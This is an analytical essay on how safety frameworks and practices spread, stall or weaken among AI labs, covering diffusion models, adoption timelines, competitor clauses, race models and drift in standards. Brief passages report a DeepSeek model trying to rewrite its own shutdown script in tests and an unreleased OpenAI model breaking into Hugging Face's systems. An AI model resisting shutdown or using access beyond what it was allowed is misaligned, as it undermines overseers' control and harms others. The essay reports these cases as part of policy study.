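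Small numbers also make the timing erratic. Fibich, Golan and Schochet (2024), in *Monotone convergence of spreading processes on networks*, prove that the expected share of adopters at any given time rises with the size of the group, so a small group lags behind the Bass curve. For twelve labs with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the sixth adoption comes at time 25 on average, while half of a very large population has adopted by about time 23. This lag is small compared with the random variation in the date of the sixth adoption, which has a standard deviation of about 11. There is a 9% chance that none of the twelve has adopted by time 20, when 42% of a large population would have. The first adoption nearly doubles the rate at which each of the other labs adopts. A slow start among a dozen labs is therefore weak evidence that a practice has stalled.

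A practice can stall even when every lab is fully informed. Suppose each of twelve labs would delay a release to run a certain test, but only if at least three rivals already did so. Two labs start anyway. The other ten each see only two adopters and wait, so the practice stays at two labs indefinitely. If a third lab joins for any reason, the remaining nine follow. The labs here need a reason to go first, and a law or joint pledge that moved just one more of them would be enough to spread the practice to all twelve.

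Publications also leave things out, partly by choice. *Innovation and Strategic Network Formation* (Dasaratha, 2019) models firms that decide how open to be. Each firm may discover one idea, and a product combines several ideas. The chance that one firm learns from another depends on the openness of both, so a secretive firm learns little. Being more open lets a firm learn more but also gives more away, and the firm earns nothing from a product once a rival knows all the ideas in it. When others share little, a firm gains by opening up because it can combine ideas that nobody else has combined. When others share a lot, it keeps hearing the same ideas and gains by becoming more secretive. These incentives balance exactly at the threshold between a sparse network and a dense one. At that point, if all firms were slightly more open, there would be far more innovation and higher average profits,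 but no firm has an incentive to open up further on its own.

Dasaratha's remedy is public innovators, such as government-funded academics, who have no reason to keep secrets and can carry ideas from one firm to another. The government institutes and nonprofits that evaluate models for several labs could plausibly do the same for safety know-how. Dasaratha's model may overstate how secretive labs would be about safety, though, because it assumes that a shared idea loses its commercial value. Firms share more when they can still profit from ideas their rivals also know. A lab does not sell its deception test, so it may lose little by explaining how to run it, unless the details would show rivals how the lab gets the most out of its models.

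### Awareness, willingness or ability

A percolation model assumes that many organisations haven't adopted a practice only because they haven't heard of it. That is hard to believe of frontier labs when the practice is published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers' safety frameworks describe many of the same methods, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The frameworks differ in how often developers will test and in how far they will go if a model proves dangerous, for example whether they would delete the model's weights or only pause development. Developers can read each other's published commitments, so ignorance is an unlikely reason for not matching a stricter one.

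In many of these cases, a lack of willingness explains the stall better than a lack of knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for incentives and accountability mechanisms, which would make little sense if developers simply hadn't heard of good practice. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that risk governance, meaning who is responsible for decisions about risk and who checks them, may be weak because companies do not use mature practices that already exist. One possible reason, which the paper offers only as an interpretation, is that companies with less capable models face less outside pressure to show that they manage risk thoroughly.

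The same study suggests that mature practices for risk analysis may not exist yet. Neither publicity nor pressure can spread a method that nobody has worked out. When a method depends on tacit knowledge, a willing lab may know about it and still be unable to run it well. The models have no separate category for such a lab. Fibich and Levin's equations would treat it as one that can never adopt, although training or an experienced hire might change that.

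Percolation theory may describe deployers better than it describes labs. Most deployers have no staff whose job is to read system cards, and many probably hear about safety practices from a supplier, a consultant or another company in the same trade. If so, some lack a practice only because nobody they deal with uses it, and a modest but steady outside source of information could do more for them than for the labs.

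## How did safety frameworks spread among AI labs?

Frontier safety frameworks are the easiest safety practice to trace from lab to lab, because each lab that adopts one publishes a dated document. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, four days before the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more signed later.

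| Period | New frameworks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| June to December 2024 | Magic, Naver | 5 |
| January to March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI | 12 |
| April 2025 to September 2026 | None | 12 |
| December 2026 | DeepSeek | 13 |

METR counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, including a draft from xAI, and Zhu also found twelve in September 2026. At METR's last check, six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai to publish one.

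The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, released its policy on 3 December 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The policy brings the total to thirteen if a 12-page summary counts as a framework. DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the world's leading models, assessing cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control separately. If a model matches the world's best in any area, DeepSeek will release its weights only with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

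### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic meant its framework to start a "race to the top", in which companies have reason to strengthen their safeguards instead of weakening them. It hoped rivals would introduce similar policies, and that these would become voluntary standards or shape new laws. In February 2026 Anthropic published its own assessment of how far these hopes had been met.

Anthropic says its framework encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own. It also noted that some companies had built classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous content) similar to its own defences against bioweapons. Anthropic also says the principles behind these policies helped inform laws in California, New York and the European Union.

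Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly failed because the evidence was too ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but those results do not show that it is high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Rivals could copy the framework's structure from a public document, but Anthropic had no clear result to convince them that they needed the more expensive safeguards.

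The timing fits Anthropic's claim better for OpenAI, which followed after three months, than for Google DeepMind, which took eight. The content of the frameworks only partly supports the claim. All three companies promise stronger safeguards if a model becomes dangerously capable. But neither rival adopted Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels", which are numbered sets of safeguards. OpenAI rates capabilities as "High" or "Critical", and Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels". A company that copies a competitor may well change the labels, but the three frameworks share a general idea that all three labs could have taken from METR.

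### Other explanations for the same dates

The three labs already shared ideas and promises before any of them had a framework. In May 2023, researchers from all three, and from the organisation that METR later split off from, co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which argued that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide about training and release. In July, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised the White House that they would test their models before release. In October, shortly before the first international AI safety summit, the UK government published guidance on safety processes for frontier developers, and OpenAI announced that it was working on its own policy. The other two labs could have developed frameworks from there without copying Anthropic, although its example may have made them move faster.

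The Seoul pledge better explains the later adoptions. The signatories agreed to release details of their danger thresholds before a summit in France, according to the law firm Freshfields. That summit took place in February 2025. Seven companies published frameworks between January and March of that year, and no more appeared after that.

A peer effect alone would not have produced that stop. After the Seoul summit, seventeen of the twenty eventual signatories still had no framework, and nine of them published one within ten months. The rest could then see twelve adopters instead of three, so a peer effect should have made them more likely to publish. If they had been only as likely to publish as the others had been, the chance that all six companies named above would still have no framework 18 months later would be about 3 in 10,000. This calculation treats the companies as alike, but those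 that missed the deadline were probably the least willing, and twelve public examples were not enough to persuade them.

The pledge explains why the frameworks exist better than it explains their contents. Signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below them. Yet METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks, with none in Naver's, Cohere's or Nvidia's. Only eight gave conditions for halting development. All twelve included promises that are easier to keep: some safeguards for deployed models, some form of oversight and a plan for updates.

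Outside advisers may also have made the frameworks more alike. The nonprofit SaferAI helped the Abu Dhabi company G42 write its framework, and METR offers to help labs that are considering one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides sample wording with blanks to fill in, which anyone may reuse freely. The draft is based mainly on the EU's guidance for developers and partly on METR's comparison of the labs' policies, so a lab that started from it would indirectly copy some of its peers' policies, even without reading them.

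### Laws that followed the labs

Three sets of rules now call for frameworks:

- California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers that train the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They must write, publish and follow a framework. If they change it materially, they have thirty days to publish the new version with a justification. Breaking their own framework can cost them up to $1 million per violation.
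- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires frontier developers to create and publish a framework.
- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

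The first twelve companies had all published something before any of these rules was final, though some may have been preparing for them. Drafts of the EU Code circulated from November 2024 and already called for a safety and security framework, so a company with European customers had a second reason to write one in early 2025.

In California, the labs' voluntary practices influenced the law that later regulated them. SB 53's opening findings, quoted in the compliance dataset *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), describe frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established voluntarily. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that across US states, bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed. If Anthropic's example influenced other labs, and their practice then shaped the law, a company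 that publishes a framework only because of SB 53 is still responding indirectly to Anthropic. A diffusion model that treats the law as a purely external influence would miss that connection.

So far, the laws seem to have changed existing frameworks more than they have produced new ones. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. Anthropic promises in a separate compliance document to explain material changes within thirty days, and Zhu found the wording of that promise almost identical to California's law.

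The six missing signatories still had no public framework nine months after SB 53 took effect. Some may be too small for the law to cover. Others may have a framework that their rivals cannot read. Mistral, for example, has signed the EU Code, which requires companies to send the full document to regulators but not to publish it. A law can therefore lead more labs to adopt frameworks without giving other labs anything to imitate.

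### Why the dates cannot separate the causes

DeepSeek's policy had many possible causes. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the Chinese government added loss of control to its official guidance on AI risks in September 2026, and that officials later announced plans for a broad AI law. Tencent, a Chinese competitor, published an 81-page system card that included tests by outside experts. Public criticism was also growing. The research firm SemiAnalysis could find published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese companies, as China Economic Review (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*.

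About a week before DeepSeek's policy came out, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's usual filters and in 12% with them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that the policy refers to a list of red lines that Concordia AI had published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. That reference is good evidence of a shared source, but nobody outside DeepSeek can tell whether Tencent's example also mattered.

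Members of a group may behave alike because they influence one another, or because they are similar and face the same conditions. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), the economist Charles Manski called the general difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about mirrors and sees a person and their reflection move together cannot tell which one causes the other to move.

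A simple equation shows why the data cannot decide between these explanations. Let A be the share of companies that publish a framework, w the share that would do so because of outside conditions alone, and b the strength of the peer effect. Then

A = w + bA, which gives A = w / (1 − b).

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories published a framework, so A is 60%. That is consistent with no peer effect, where w is 60% and b is zero, but equally consistent with a w of 30% and a b of 0.5, or a w of 12% and a b of 0.8. A law that raised w by five percentage points would raise the share of companies with a framework by five points in the first case, ten in the second and 25 in the third.

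The timing of adoption can sometimes help show how a practice spread. In *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (2009), the economist H. Peyton Young showed that different mechanisms produce adoption curves with different shapes. If companies ignore one another and adopt at their own pace, the rate of adoption falls from the start, because the quickest companies adopt first.

If companies adopt a practice through contact with adopters, growth can speed up at first, but only within limits. In the Bass model, each remaining company adopts at a rate of p + qf, where f is the share of companies that have already adopted. Dividing that rate by f gives p/f + q, which can only fall as f rises. Differences between companies make this ratio fall faster, since the most receptive ones adopt early. If the ratio rises instead, simple contact cannot explain the curve. Companies may be waiting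 until enough others have adopted, or until they have seen enough evidence that the practice works. Young found such a rise in the early spread of hybrid maize among farmers in Iowa.

The same calculation is possible for the twenty Seoul signatories:

| Period | Adopters at the start | New adopters | Monthly rate per remaining company | Rate divided by share of adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2 | 3 | 1.4% | 0.14 |
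| January to March 2025 | 5 | 7 | 15.6% | 0.62 |
| April 2025 to September 2026 | 12 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The last column rises more than fourfold in early 2025, when the French summit pushed all the companies at once. Young's test assumes that no outside event does this, so we can't reliably use the rise to rule out simple contact or to infer that companies had been waiting for others to go first.

The result is also fragile. If three of the seven companies had published in December 2024 instead of early 2025, the first two figures would both be 0.28 and the acceleration would disappear. The seven also shared a deadline, so their decisions were not independent and together may count as little more than a single observation.

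No published study appears to have fitted a peer-learning model to AI labs' safety practices. Most of the research Zhu reviews either grades frameworks at one point in time or measures what companies disclose. Zhu's own study tracks each company's revisions but does not estimate whether a change at one company makes the same change more likely at another.

The wording of the frameworks may be better evidence of imitation than their dates. Zhu has released a collection of nearly all the public versions. If an unusual passage appeared in one company's framework and later in a rival's, a common deadline would not explain it, though a shared adviser might. If labs below the revenue limit in California's law adopted changes that the law had forced on their larger rivals, peer influence would be a likely reason.

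### What the labs have not copied

The labs left many of one another's practices out of their frameworks. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* measured how many by scoring the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

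The researchers also calculated a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among its peers for each criterion. Suppose there were only two criteria, and one lab scored 90% on the first and 10% on the second, while another scored 10% and 50%. Their averages would be 50% and 30%, but a lab that copied the better practice on each criterion would average 70%.

| Area | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
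|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The typical company could triple its score by copying from public documents. Even Anthropic could gain 20 points by borrowing from companies that rank below it. Meta, for example, describes concrete, step-by-step scenarios in which its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and only xAI does anything similar.

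The gap between the median and highest scores is widest in governance. Anthropic scored 75% for documenting an executive role responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit. One reason may be that companies are unwilling to give a risk officer the power to delay a release.

Labs have little to copy in other areas. No company commits to a process for discovering unknown kinds of risk, and none scored above 10% on that criterion. A lab that imitated its peers perfectly would still reach only 54% overall and 39% in risk analysis. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so a low score does not mean that a company falls below an accepted minimum for AI.

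The peer ceiling probably overstates how much good practice exists, because scoring errors are likely to have raised the highest of twelve scores. If all twelve frameworks were equally good and errors typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest would still be about 16 points above the average. SaferAI's researchers checked one another's scores to reduce such errors, and the 55-point gap in governance is too large for them to explain. G42's third place, with 24%, calls for more caution because SaferAI had helped write the framework it was grading.

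Like the counts of frameworks, these scores measure only what companies have promised. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in its research in 2022, but when a company's framework omits a practice, outsiders cannot tell whether the company still follows it. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where it would normally report them.

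*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight promises, which the first of them made in July 2023. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no relevant public disclosure. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences, but other labs then can't imitate them.

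## Do weaker standards spread the same way?

The models described so far apply equally to adopting a practice that reduces harm and to dropping one. If labs copy rivals that seem to be doing well, and some of those rivals have stopped running a slow safety test, the omission can spread from lab to lab.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to model an AI race. The model is based on evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members tend to copy the most successful strategy.

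### A race between safe and unsafe developers

Two developers race towards a large prize, such as dominating a field of business with AI. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one skips them and moves at a faster speed, s. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers that finish together share it. But an unsafe developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned, with probability p if it skips precautions in every round and p/2 if it skips them in half the rounds.

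In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the prize is worth 10,000 and a safe developer needs 100 rounds to reach it, so winning alone would earn it 100 per round. With s = 1.5, an unsafe developer reaches it in 67 rounds and earns 150 per round, unless a disaster occurs. The table shows average earnings per round and omits product income and the cost of precautions, which are tiny by comparison.

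| Chance of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

In the 60% row, both developers do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe, but each can gain by switching to unsafe conduct, whatever the other does.

From time to time a developer compares its average payoff with that of a randomly chosen peer. It copies the peer's strategy with probability

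1 / (1 + e^(−β × payoff difference)),

where the difference is the peer's payoff minus its own, and β measures how strongly payoffs influence the decision. If β is 1 and the peer earns 1 more, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. If the peer earns 1 less, it is 27%, so developers sometimes copy a strategy that does worse. If β is 0, they ignore payoffs and toss a coin.

If half the developers in a large population are safe and the chance of disaster is 60%, unsafe developers earn 45 on average and safe ones 25. With β at 0.1, the value Han and colleagues used, a safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one switches 88% of the time. An unsafe developer that compares itself with a safe one switches only 12% of the time, so unsafe conduct spreads.

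In a short race, developers as a group earn more from safe conduct when p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% if s is 1.5. But copying favours safe conduct only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, imitation leads developers to unsafe conduct, which leaves them all worse off. Han and colleagues argue that regulation helps in this range but could do harm below it, where unsafe conduct spreads and also earns developers more. They found the same thresholds for disasters that hurt every developer in the race, but their calculation counts only developers' earnings and leaves out harm to the public.

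Safe conduct can fail to spread even when the chance of disaster is above 78%. At 90%, a developer whose rivals are all unsafe still earns more by being unsafe, with a payoff of 7.5 rather than 0. On the payoffs in the table, safe conduct then spreads only once about 18% of developers are safe. At a 70% chance of disaster, the share needed is 82%. Chance events early on can therefore decide which standard spreads here too.

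When the prize is very distant, income from ordinary products matters more than speed, and safe conduct usually prevails. Imitation can then lead to too much caution, because developers may settle on safe conduct even when the risk is so low that they would all earn more without it. More racers make short races more dangerous, since one careless developer is enough to beat all the careful ones.

Later versions relax some of these assumptions. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) adds rewards and penalties, and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) places unequal developers in networks, so a developer no longer races against all the others equally.

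The basic model assumes that a developer sees what its peers earn and copies the conduct that goes with it, but a real lab can't easily tell whether a rival is succeeding because it skipped a test or because it has better researchers. The model also assumes that skipping precautions always saves time, although some safety work also makes a product better. Han and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conduct might also lengthen the race, for example by damaging public trust in AI. They used a model because data on the race were scarce.

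### What people did in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the model on 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. A safe move took a player one step forward, while an unsafe move took them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front won a prize, but each unsafe move raised the winner's risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

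The data supported neither preregistered hypothesis. People played no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. The best predictor was the rival's last move. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of switching to unsafe play were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for that is weaker. These patterns are correlations from an exploratory analysis. The game was also short, and only the player who took a risk could suffer from it.

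A developer may match a rival's move for fear of losing, even if it thinks the rival is being reckless. This is different from copying a strategy because it has worked well. The 2019 model included a conditional strategy that starts safe and then repeats the rival's previous move. Fernández Domingos and Han added one that starts unsafe and then follows the same rule. If two developers use the same one of these strategies, both stay as safe or unsafe as they started.

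### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some labs' frameworks include a similar condition, a competitor clause that lets the developer relax a safeguard if rivals do not apply a comparable one. The logic is close to that of the conditional strategies, but the link is an inference, since nobody appears to have analysed these clauses with a race model.

Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace Anthropic's clause to its first framework. They note that the original exception was narrow and that the second version broadened it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found related terms at Meta and Google DeepMind.

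| Date | Developer | What the framework allows |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Loosening restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Lowering safeguards if another developer passes, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without "equivalent" ones |
| Early 2025 | Meta | Applying a danger threshold only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
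| April 2025 | OpenAI | Adjusting requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Weighing how much risk a model adds to that from competitors when deciding whether to deploy it |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Withholding some stronger future safeguards unless competitors have them or Anthropic has a clear lead |

Meta's term is loosely similar to the others. A danger that other models already pose would not count as unique, though the term does not mention rivals' safeguards.

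OpenAI's clause is an exception to the rule in its *Preparedness Framework* that the company does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Before using the exception, OpenAI says it would confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected anyway.

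Relative standards could weaken gradually. Suppose two labs take turns releasing models, and each allows itself 10% more risk (an invented figure) than the other's latest model. After seven releases the risk has nearly doubled, although each step was small. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, but the company itself judges whether an increase is meaningful. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raises the opposite concern that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

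### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In its earlier frameworks, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

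The policy kept the existing safeguards, including those meant to stop models from helping with biological and chemical weapons. It made protecting model weights against the most capable state-backed thieves an industry recommendation. Anthropic also promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

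- If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

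The first two apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether one of these situations has arisen.

The third commitment is to imitate good practice, and Williams and Freund hope other companies will copy it. But they also point out that the old policy began with strict future safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if rivals fell short, while the new one begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals do the same or Anthropic is well ahead. If every lab adopted the second approach, the stronger safeguards could stall, like the test in the earlier example that most labs would run only after three rivals had.

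### Erosion or honesty?

The Future of Life Institute treats Anthropic's change as part of a wider retreat. Its *AI Safety Index* of July 2026 reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached danger limits, some citing conditions tied to competitors. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

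The index uses 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Its seven graders, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, applied absolute standards, and the Future of Life Institute averaged their grades. Anthropic still came first, with a C+. Each reviewer chose their own weights and the individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how far the panel agreed. The institute also has its own views on these questions. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and the institute helped fund the race model and the experiment described above.

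Williams and Freund share some of the critics' concerns. In their view, a pause would have been a believable signal that a lab had found serious danger, because pausing is costly. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment would not provoke the same reaction. They also fear that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything comparable to its risk reports. And they argue that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

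In its defence, Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, adds that some of the security the old policy seemed to require is not currently possible. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a pause.

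Williams and Freund side with Anthropic, with some reservations. They already thought a real pause was unlikely, and they consider it better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise that nobody will follow. This is a good argument for being open about the change, but it is less convincing as a defense of how far the change went, because Anthropic could have dropped the pause and still made firmer promises about things it controls. For example, Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals.

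Several labs have since said they would support a slowdown under the right conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But no company has offered to go first, and each proposal depends on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that others can verify.

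### Did the labs copy one another?

The dates are consistent with copying. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, OpenAI announced one in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added its provision in September 2025. The latter two changes came before Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, so any influence from Anthropic must have come from its earlier clause.

The wording offers little evidence that the companies copied one another directly. Anthropic's 2024 clause applied when a rival was about to cross a threshold, while OpenAI's applies after a rival has released a system. Google DeepMind's provision concerns the risk a model adds and has no such trigger. METR may be a shared source, as with the frameworks themselves. In 2023 it suggested that companies leave themselves room to continue if less careful developers rushed ahead, and OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance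 Framework* that its approach draws on METR's proposal.

Competition could have led all three labs to the same idea without any of them reading the others' frameworks. Anthropic gives competition as its main reason. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed that labs and governments act together to keep safety in step with capabilities, so it too treats the pace of development as a shared problem. On this evidence, a common response to competition explains the clauses at least as well as imitation does. Competition and imitation can also combine, since a lab under pressure may find it easier to relax a promise after a respected rival has done so.

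A lab can tighten its safeguards despite pressure to relax them. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed some work after deciding that its upcoming model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Another of its unreleased models had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also began rewriting its framework and tightened its monitoring. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "Critical" rating, which requires stronger safeguards. Although OpenAI had a competitor clause throughout, it slowed down without waiting for its rivals to do the same. However, the pause was only partial and came after its own public failure.

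### Drift inside a single company

Standards can also weaken in a company that pays no attention to its peers. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the normalisation of deviance, people gradually come to accept a practice that breaks a safety norm, because they repeat it and no disaster follows.

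Safety standards can weaken without anyone being reckless or copying another organisation. Before the *Challenger* accident, for example, engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. By the night before the launch, engineers who wanted to delay it had to prove that flying was unsafe, although managers should have had to show that it was safe.

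Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms behind such drift and argue that all four are at work in AI companies:

- Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- Past success gives false reassurance, a problem that also affects what labs learn from one another's records.
- The division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Outside overseers lose their independence, as when Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf.

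Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their argument rests on an analogy with *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX crashes. They chose cases that had ended in disaster because investigators had documented them thoroughly. These cases can show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster, because they leave out organisations that relaxed a rule and came to no harm. The researchers also concede that changes to AI companies' policies are consistent with learning as well as drift.

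A change at Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell why a lab relaxed a standard. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of safeguards, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company explained that few employees could steal a model and that such a theft would not significantly affect the risks in question. A lab might make this change because the requirement was badly chosen or because it could not meet the requirement in time. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give such teams fuller versions of its publications. Its reasons are even harder to judge because it did not clearly explain the change.

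Barkett and colleagues propose comparing the dates of policy changes with the dates of other events. A company that is learning should revise its policy after new information about safety, while a company whose standards are drifting should become more permissive after competitive events, and its competitor clauses should become more entrenched. OpenAI's tightening in August 2026 fits the learning pattern, because it followed a breach and a worrying assessment of a new model. Anthropic's version 3.0 fits the drift pattern better, although Anthropic also says it learned from the old policy's faults. The test will often be hard to apply, because a rival's release of a much stronger model is both a competitive threat and new information about what AI can do.

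## What can a lab learn from another lab's record?

In Han and colleagues' race model, developers see what their peers earn and copy the behavior that is profitable. The benefits of a safety practice are much harder to see, because they are incidents that do not happen. A lab that sees a rival go a year without an incident would probably have seen the same thing if the rival had taken no precautions.

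### How many quiet years would it take?

Suppose that a lab has a 2% chance of a serious incident each year, and that a certain practice cuts it to 1%. (Both figures are invented.) A practice that prevented half of all serious incidents would be very valuable. To detect its effect, a researcher could compare lab-years with the practice and lab-years without it, where a lab-year is one lab operating for one year. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no more than a 5% chance of finding one if the practice does nothing. The standard formula gives the number of lab-years for each group:

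(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300.

The normal distribution gives 1.96 for the 5% significance level and 0.84 for 80% power. A researcher would expect about 46 incidents in one group and 23 in the other. If six of twelve labs used the practice, collecting that much data would take about 385 years.

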